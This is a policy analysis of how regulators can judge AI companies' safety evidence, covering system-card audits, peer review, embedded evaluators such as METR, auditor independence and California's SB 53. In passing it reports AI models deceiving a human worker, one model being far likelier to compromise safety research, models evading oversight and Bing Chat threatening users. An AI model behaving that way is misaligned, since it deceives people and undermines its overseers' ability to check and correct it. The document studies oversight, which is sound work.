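The two claims about evaluations can both be true. A rough test may be good enough for a company to base precautions on but too unreliable for a state to base a fine on. The science is also young, as Newsom's expert report acknowledged. Yew and Judge don't claim that safety techniques are ineffective. Their evidence on evaluations shows what companies argued, not whether the argument changed a law.

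Events since 2023 only partly fit their account. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 later required safety frameworks, and the EU required evaluations by law. A paper written mostly by company employees had called for mandatory audits. Regulation still came, and evaluations supplied much of its content.

### Do companies set their own standard of care?

The standard of care is the level of caution that the law expects. The argument that best-practice clauses let AI companies set their own has four premises:

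1. The law refers to current practice instead of fixing a requirement.
2. Companies developed most of the current methods.
3. Companies can keep a costly method from becoming accepted by not using it.
4. Nobody outside the industry can demand more than accepted practice.

If all of these are true, a company can meet its duty by doing what it and its rivals already do.

In California, the phrase "industry consensus" makes the companies' agreement the test, so a method that several large developers reject would be unlikely to qualify. The attorney general can enforce a company's framework, but no official can order the company to adopt a better method.

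The argument is weaker in the EU. A single laboratory can advance the state of the art by publishing a better method, even if no company wants to use it. The AI Office can also find a company's methods inadequate, and following the Code is, by its own terms, not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Companies still have an advantage, because they know far more than the AI Office about what their tests can and can't detect.

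Defenders of open standards can reply that these tighten as practice improves, without new legislation. Courts can also find that a whole industry has been careless. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm, on the grounds that the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind what was prudent. SB 53 creates no general duty of care, so this reasoning would mainly help people who sued after suffering harm.

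Industry best practice can also become less demanding. The Code defines it by what providers accept "at any given point in time", so an expensive test could cease to be best practice if most providers dropped it. The state of the art is less likely to decline, because a published method remains known after companies stop using it. But a company that publishes an expensive new method may then have to use it, which gives the company a reason to keep the method private.

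Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes letting federal agencies turn the best practices in industry commitments into formal standards and hold companies to them. Companies would still supply many of the methods, but the agencies would decide which were good enough and when to require better ones.

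## Would peer review have helped?

Companies supply much of the evidence behind AI rules and many of the methods, and rules inherit the errors of their evidence. Company reports carry a conflict of interest, and outsiders can't check them. Independent specialists could review this material before officials use it, but the claim that they would find the errors is much weaker than it sounds. Regulators who relied only on reviewed work would also lose some of the most useful evidence.

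### Do rules inherit errors?

Peer review would not always have helped. The fitting mistake in DeepMind's scaling paper made no difference to a compute threshold. Nobody published a calculation supporting the 10^26 threshold, so reviewers would have had none to check. California Assembly committee staff left important caveats out of their summaries of two system cards, but most of those caveats were already in the cards, so reviewing the cards would not have helped.

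The premise is strongest where a law lets companies decide what it requires. SB 53 holds a large developer to the thresholds in its own framework, so a badly calculated threshold becomes part of the developer's legal duty. Suppose Halden, the invented company, promises extra safeguards for any model with uplift of 5× or more, but its trial can't produce a ratio above 4, as may have been true of Anthropic's Claude 4 trial. No model could trigger the safeguards, however dangerous it was, and Halden would still be keeping its promise.

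### What auditors found in company reports

Companies have a conflict of interest because they are reporting on products they want to sell. Several audits since 2025 have examined how far outsiders can check those reports.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests that all three researchers had helped write. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one company, but no company met any of the other seven. No report included a sample question, described in full how testers had elicited the model's abilities, or stated what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The researchers had picked these reports because they were among the most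 detailed, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

Some of the gaps changed how the results looked. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 percent on a virology test, the same as its older model o1. OpenAI had used an easier version in which each question has a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, ran the harder version it recommends, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI may not have known it was using the less informative version. But anyone who relied on the card would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology.

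Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of that test. Even so, a policymaker would want to know that the model performed at about expert level, which the company's chart didn't show.

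The audit covered only benchmark tests in three reports from spring 2025, and its authors thought that reporting had generally become more detailed.

Other critics have asked whether the results support the companies' conclusions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on AI Lab Watch, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why strong test results should indicate safety. A related post, *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*, uses o3 as an example. The model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to but below its "High" risk threshold, without explaining how the results supported this. These posts are critical readings, not scored audits, but Reed and colleagues found the same gap between results and conclusions.

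Similar problems appeared in 2026. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. Simula also complains that Anthropic put a reassuring headline over the result of a British government test, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, though, and a sevenfold rise from 0.1 percent would be much less alarming than one from 10 percent. Simula finds similar problems in OpenAI's documents and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than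 its rivals in some areas.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four companies an F. Seven outside experts set the grades, which reflect how much a company tests its models and lets others test them, as well as what it reports.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule checked 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Only 26.3 percent of the safety claims were well supported, and 28.1 percent had no support. These documents differ from the long system cards that leading companies publish, so the percentages don't apply to those cards.

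Even a report by an outside evaluator can be hard to assess. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Some products have no safety report at all. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a study that identified 13 highly autonomous AI agents. The developers of only four had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

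Outsiders can therefore check whether a company's reasoning is coherent, but they usually can't rerun its tests. In most of machine learning, researchers are expected to disclose more when a claim matters more, but a company that says its model gives no dangerous help with weapons almost never publishes the test protocol or the reasons for its threshold. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidential inversion". The paper's evidence is examples and its authors' own ratings, not a count, but the audits support the same conclusion.

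### How many errors do reviewers find?

Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial of 607 *BMJ* reviewers that tested whether training would help. The researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers. The average reviewer found only about 2.6 to 3 of the nine, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review.

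Journals generally use more than one reviewer, which should catch more errors. If each of three reviewers independently had a one-in-three chance of finding any given error, together they would find about 70 percent of the errors (1 − (2/3)³). In practice they would probably find fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes.

Training reviewers doesn't seem to help. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve their reports, although the estimate was imprecise. Adding a statistician to the reviewers was more promising. A statistician might well have questioned the correction OpenAI applied in its GPT-4 uplift study.

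Errors also get through peer review at the venues where AI companies publish. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used an error checker built on GPT-5 to examine 2,500 published papers from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences and the journal TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 83 percent. Most were minor, but 30.8 percent of the NeurIPS papers had at least one flagged mistake that might affect the results or how people understood them. In a separate test, the checker missed 40 percent of the errors the researchers had planted, so the true number of mistakes may be higher.

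The study didn't compare papers before and after review, so it can't show how many mistakes the reviewers removed. It does give one reason to expect reviewers to miss some mistakes, since submissions to ICLR rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026 and the number of careful reviewers probably hasn't kept pace.

Reviewers have particular trouble noticing what a paper leaves out. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. AI reviewers have the same weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had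 reported every measure they took. Litvak did not count false alarms or check every planted error by hand, and newer models may do better.

This matters because omissions are the main fault auditors found in company reports. Reed and colleagues noticed them because they started from a list of what a good report should contain. A reviewer who is asked only for an opinion might miss them.

### Six safeguards, and what a referee could have caught

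Peer review is only an expert reading of a finished paper, though people often use the term as shorthand for a set of scientific safeguards. A journal can provide review without requiring the other safeguards. The table matches six of them to problems with the company evidence on compute, system cards and uplift.

| Safeguard | Error or gap | Could a journal referee have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
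| Methods fixed in advance | Uplift: whether GPT-4's effect on accuracy counted as significant depended on how many comparisons OpenAI corrected for | Yes, but too late to change the plan for the trial |
| Full reporting | System card: OpenAI described GPT-4 deceiving a worker but not how often it did such things. Uplift: Anthropic did not show how it calculated its limits of 2.8× and 5× | Yes, by asking for the missing information |
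| Access to data and models | Compute: OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders had to estimate it | A referee could see the gap but not fill it |
| Independence | Uplift: Amazon chose the conditions under which its own model's uplift would count as "material" | A referee could point out the conflict but not remove it |
| Replication | Compute: DeepMind's scaling paper had a fitting error, which Epoch AI found by redoing the analysis | In principle, but the conference's reviewers missed it |
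| Duty to correct | System cards and incident reports: Anthropic accepted its models' stated beliefs about the 2026 hacking incidents, then revised its view voluntarily | No, because the new analysis came after publication |

Referees could therefore have caught the reporting gaps. They also have some power that an outside auditor lacks, because an editor can refuse to publish until the authors supply what is missing.

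The Chinese company DeepSeek put its R1 model through peer review. CGTN's *DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM* (2025) reports that *Nature* published the study in September 2025. Macau Post Daily's article of the same title says the supplementary material disclosed the model's training cost for the first time. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, welcomed the precedent and said that without such openness it would be very hard to tell whether AI systems pose risks. The paper still drew criticism after acceptance, and in *Behind the Paper* a researcher describes publishing a critique of its methods and ethical governance.

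Ordinary conference review doesn't guarantee access or replication either. Vishwarupe and colleagues urge NeurIPS to require reproducible evidence for safety claims, which implies that it doesn't already.

A duty to correct would address a different weakness, which is that companies often change their safety frameworks without clearly saying so. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether the companies had disclosed the changes. Companies' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64 percent of the important changes. Under a looser standard, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, 30 percent were still undisclosed. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, companies failed to disclose 70 percent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52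 percent of those that strengthened them.

These estimates need checking because Zhu used AI models for the first round of coding and for the reliability tests, and no second person coded the changes independently. Companies also differ in how much they disclose about their revisions. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so anyone can see every edit, while xAI published no account of its revisions. Peer review of the original frameworks would not have revealed these later changes.

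### Bias in the research as a whole

Even if reviewers caught every error in the papers they read, the literature as a whole could still mislead a regulator. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that several biases affect which evidence exists.

Companies disclose selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn much from the incident.

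Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. Developers can fairly easily detect a model's openly prejudiced statements and train it to stop making them. Subtler prejudice in how models describe people is harder to measure, and it has persisted in models that no longer make such statements. A regulator who counted published results could wrongly conclude that a harm doesn't exist because few researchers have studied it.

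A journal can't easily find independent referees, because many of the researchers it could ask have ties to the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which most of the computer science academics examined had received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

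Calls for better evidence sometimes come from people with such ties. Casper and colleagues point to a 2024 article that urged "science- and evidence-based AI policy" without disclosing that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, co-founded the AI company World Labs. She also co-led Newsom's expert report, which lists her under Stanford University. These ties may not have influenced anyone's conclusions, but readers could have taken them into account if they had been disclosed.

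Academic work can be biased in the opposite direction from company reports. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on model testing, warns that published attacks on models may over-represent the attacks that worked. Developers may emphasise the defences they tested and leave out attacks they never tried. Reading both kinds of source helps, but their biases won't necessarily cancel out.

### The cost of waiting

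Casper and colleagues worry most about governments that wait for better evidence before they regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by making them assess risks and report incidents. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

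By that logic, California should not wait for peer-reviewed proof of catastrophic risk before requiring companies to publish their test methods. If the risk turns out to be small, companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork. A mistaken ban on a model could do far more harm, so a ban needs stronger evidence.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing about costs and motives. They plausibly describe the downside of registering large models as practically negligible, but their 15 proposals also include independent risk assessments, which cost more. They reply that leading companies have already promised many of these measures, though that doesn't help smaller developers who haven't. They also set a politician's letter about SB 1047 beside old statements from people who opposed action on tobacco and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The wording is similar, but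 someone who sincerely thought the evidence was weak would write much the same letter.

Peer review also takes longer than the useful life of many models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, eight months before the reviewed paper appeared. If Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 had taken as long, the reviewed version would have come out in October, four months after Anthropic released Fable 5. *EvalSafetyGap* also points out that a company can change a model's weights, filters or instructions without renaming the model, so a reviewed paper may not describe the product people are using.

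Companies also know their models better than anyone else. They see how unreleased models behave and keep the logs when something goes wrong. METR and Redwood Research could investigate OpenAI's hacking incident only because OpenAI allowed it. If officials waited for a journal to accept companies' evidence before using it, they would usually have to base rules on older models and less complete information.

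### What tobacco shows

In Newsom's expert report, Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry as a case study. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that called for more studies. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. The companies' evidence became public only after decades of lawsuits, and a 1998 settlement committed the largest of them to pay an estimated $200 billion or more over its first 25 years.

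One lesson is to distrust research from an industry that faces regulation. To delay action, the tobacco companies exploited the normal scientific habit of asking for more research. That supports Casper and colleagues' warning, but it also means peer review would have been a poor defence, because a study can be sound enough to publish and still serve mainly to keep a settled question open.

The tobacco case is also a reason to make companies disclose what they know. The most damaging evidence against the tobacco companies was in their own files, and no journal had reviewed it. A regulator who accepted only peer-reviewed work would have had to ignore it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require disclosure and have independent experts verify what companies disclose, because the tobacco companies misled the public even when good evidence was available.

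They add that AI companies may not share the tobacco companies' motives. AI companies have published some evidence against their own products. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached its highest level of cybersecurity risk, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out dangerous abilities. Such admissions deserve more trust than reassurances because they usually go against the company's interests, although a frightening result can also advertise how powerful a model is. An official could reasonably take precautions based on a company's unreviewed warning and still ask for independent evidence before accepting its claim that a model is safe.

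## How regulators could check company evidence

Officials who can't wait for journal review still have to decide how far to trust a company's report. They can use the document alone to check who wrote it, which version they read and where each claim came from. Testing the evidence itself requires access to the company's models, staff or records. Checking documents costs little and requires no new law, so it makes sense to start there.

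### Marking company sources

The *International AI Safety Report* marks "industry-affiliated references" with an asterisk. In the 2025 edition, a source gets the mark if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint and at least half its authors worked for a for-profit AI company.

The cut-off at half misses some influential papers. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which gave an early example of a threshold at 10^26 operations, would not get an asterisk, because only eight of its 24 authors worked at AI companies. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* would get one, since 13 of its 21 authors did. The criterion also ignores funding, so a trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for could go unmarked. Nor does an asterisk show whether anyone reviewed the source.

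Companies also comment on the report before publication. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the reviewers of the 2026 edition, along with about 30 civil society organisations. The independent writing team had full discretion over which comments to accept.

A legislature's staff could quickly adopt the asterisk, and could improve it with separate marks for affiliation, funding and review status. In the California committee's analysis of SB 53, two of the four examples of models evading oversight would have been marked as coming from companies.

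### The climate panel's glacier error

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate research for governments, reported that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views. The panel withdrew the claim in January 2010.

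The panel already required authors to check the quality of unreviewed sources, and some reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. The authors neither followed the rule nor dealt properly with the questions. After an outside inquiry, the panel tightened its procedure. Authors must now give priority to peer-reviewed work and take extra responsibility for checking anything else. They can't use blogs, social media or personal communications, and should generally avoid newspapers and magazines. If a source isn't publicly available, they must supply a copy that reviewers can request.

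Officials should apply two parts of this to AI: tracing a claim to its original source, and keeping a copy, since a company can revise a system card after someone cites it. The ban on blogs would do harm because AI companies and their evaluators publish most of their incident reports as web posts. A legislature that followed the ban would have had to ignore nearly everything known about the attack on Hugging Face.

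### Federal rules on scientific evidence

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a peer-review bulletin in December 2004, largely because practice varied across federal agencies. Under the bulletin, an agency must arrange a peer review of "influential" scientific information before publishing it. The requirements are stricter for a scientific assessment that could have an effect of more than $500 million in a year, or that is novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. For these assessments, the agency should generally choose reviewers from outside its own staff, and it must publish their report and its response.

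AI regulators could usefully adopt the rule that an official who relies on evidence must get it reviewed, whether or not its author submits it to a journal. The official can also ask reviewers a narrow question, such as whether a company's trial was large enough to rule out danger. An agency can skip the review when a health or safety matter is urgent, which would matter for AI, where a model may be out of date within months.

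The choice of reviewers can bias the result, though. OMB's 2003 draft discouraged agencies from choosing reviewers who received grants from them. Critics objected that this would exclude many academics while leaving industry scientists eligible, and OMB relaxed the rule. The bulletin also applies only to information that federal agencies publish. It doesn't bind California or the EU, and it gives reviewers no right to see a company's private data.

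President Trump's Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, followed in May 2025. The order cites falsified data, studies that others could not reproduce, and government decisions that it presents as bad science. It directs agencies to use science that is reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest, and to publish the data and models behind influential findings where the law allows. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, partly because it puts political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations.

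AI regulators could usefully adopt the duty to publish data and state uncertainty. They should be more careful about requiring reproducibility. Outsiders can't rerun most company safety tests, so an agency that rejected all irreproducible evidence would have to disregard a company's warning about its own model. It would be better to require reproducible evidence when a company wants officials to relax a precaution.

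### Laboratory rules for drugs and chemicals

In the 1970s, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which did a large share of the country's toxicity testing, had fabricated results. Courts later convicted three of its former officials. The FDA's rules on good laboratory practice took effect in 1979, and many other countries have since adopted similar ones.

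Under these rules, the manufacturer still pays for the safety study and may run it in its own laboratory. But scientists must write a protocol before they start and record the reason for every later change. A quality assurance unit, independent of the people running the study, inspects the work and signs a statement for the final report. The laboratory keeps the raw data, which government inspectors can compare with the report. Inspectors can also disqualify a laboratory that breaks the rules.

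This precedent fits AI better than the others because drug regulators also have to rely on evidence from the seller. Suppose Halden, the invented company, plans an uplift trial. Its staff would have to record in advance how many people will take part, which model they will use and what result would trigger safeguards. The quality assurance unit might then notice that Halden's limit of 5× can't be reached because the highest possible ratio is 4×. Afterwards, an inspector could pick 20 test runs at random and check their logs against Halden's system card.

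Good laboratory practice rules protect against fraud and poor records, but they don't make a test sensitive enough to find the danger. Some toxicologists argued that regulators gave too much weight to industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, because the studies followed these rules, even though some used methods that would miss small effects. Likewise, a test of an AI model's hacking ability could have perfect records but fail to draw out the model's full ability. Drug and chemical regulators also specify many of the tests that companies must run, whereas AI regulators mostly don't.

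Requiring the paperwork for every test a company runs on an unfinished model would be excessive. A regulator could require it only for tests the company uses to show that it has met a legal duty or stayed below a capability threshold.

### Reporting standards

The STREAM checklist is a cheaper way to make company evidence easier to check. It covers benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks, and Reed and colleagues used it to audit three companies' reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it as a preprint in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

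The checklist covers six areas: how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people or other baselines scored, and what the company concluded. The preprint includes a three-page template, which should take a company little time to fill in because whoever ran the test already knows most of the answers.

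California lacks an equivalent. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the results, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer can comply with a summary that omits the baseline. Legislators could ask for the missing items without deciding how dangerous a model must be before anyone acts.

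Companies could learn to fill in every box on a checklist without testing more rigorously. Some details, such as sample questions about weapons, shouldn't be public, but a company could show them to a government laboratory. STREAM is an unreviewed preprint, so a regulator should try it on several reports before making it compulsory.

### Testing by governments

A government laboratory can test a model without relying on the company's account of it. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, have tested models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. Their staff can also use classified weapons knowledge that a company's testers or a journal's referees may lack.

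When access is voluntary, the company can decide which version to share and how long the testers have, and many people will read the results only as the company presents them in its system card. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and its right of access includes source code. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

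Even compulsory testing can start too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models internally, which a tester with only a copy of the model can't see.

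### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

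The terms differ a good deal. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six people for four months (Apollo); six weeks (Transluce) |
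| Access | Roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, data and monitoring records that OpenAI selects for each assessment |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone not on an approved list |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports, but can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
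| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Commenting on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The other two OpenAI assessments have different purposes. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

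In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Those points are reasonable for a pilot, but the access falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz largely agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors.

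METR's earlier reviews show what access can add. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey about model use whose sample and questions made it weak evidence. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. State officials would want to know about that disagreement, since SB 53 leaves such thresholds to companies.

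Each review appeared about three months after the report it examined. That is slow compared with the pace of new model releases, but much faster than the eight months between DeepSeek's release of R1 and the peer-reviewed paper on it.

### What the evaluators can't publish

Alongside the November review, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny describes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including figures on training compute. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

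Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described this material as confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It had the right to redact anything non-public, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR started the work in August, so an agreement that predated the announcement may have applied.

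METR was free to state its main conclusions and list what it couldn't discuss, so outsiders can learn what METR thinks but can't check most of its reasons. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would gain less from hiring friendly ones.

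Some secrecy is justified. Publishing detailed training methods could help a careless rival, and describing a monitoring system's weak points could help a model or a thief get past it. A regulator could reduce many of these risks by receiving the full report in confidence while the public gets a redacted version.

California already has a confidential channel, but for different information. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public can't request these summaries under the state's records law. The developers write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 doesn't require them to attach an evaluator's report.

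Embedded evaluators may also lack the legal protection that an employee has for reporting a danger. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the relevant risks, and a late change to the bill removed contractors. An evaluator employed by METR would probably not qualify.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

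Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

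METR seems fairly independent financially. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

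METR's dependence on access is harder to remove. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. An evaluator that hopes to return next year has a reason to be tactful, even if it never consciously softens a finding.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to reduce this kind of dependence. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid those auditors from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely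 that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories also reduced their pollution.

The effect could well be smaller for AI, because a smokestack reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. The basic design would still work. A regulator could charge large developers a fee, assign evaluators from an approved list and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Truly random assignment would be difficult because only a handful of organisations are qualified, but the regulator could at least stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

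The US government's current plan leaves the choice with the companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made a voluntary commitment to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before the standards they should audit against are set.

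Regulators may have more trouble finding qualified staff than finding money. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). Two studies of that size a year at each of the six companies would take about 330 person-weeks, or roughly seven people working full-time. That would cost very little compared with what these companies spend on computing. However, each study answers only a few questions, and people with the right skills can usually earn more at the companies.

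### How to correct a definition

Better evidence helps only if regulators can change the rules in response. In the EU, the Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period.

The Act also created a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission can then investigate the model or add it to those with the heavier duties, whatever its training compute. The panel can't change the threshold, and the quality of its alerts will depend on the evidence its members can get.

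SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, but the department can only advise the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027 and does not appear to have come out as of 5 December 2026.

A bill based on that advice and passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to pass it as an urgent measure. In the meantime, better algorithms would make the threshold even more outdated.

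Letting the attorney general adjust the law's coverage would have allowed a faster response, but legislators removed that power before SB 53 passed. They also dropped the independent audits, which would have started in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The audits would not have begun yet, so removing them has had little practical effect. The loss of the attorney general's power already matters, because nobody in the state government can now adjust the law's coverage in response to new evidence. A fair objection to that power was that it would have let the official who enforces the law also decide who must obey it. Legislators could have addressed this by giving the power to another agency and limiting how far it could move the threshold.

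### A worked example: Anthropic's compute statement

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations. The disclosure reached the Department four weeks before the Department's report was due. It is an unreviewed company post with no figures for individual models.

The Department should start by saving a dated copy of the statement and asking which models it covers, since "most" could mean six out of eleven or ten out of eleven. The company should list every model it released in 2026 and state whether each one's total training compute is above or below SB 53's threshold, counting both the original run and later training, as the law does.

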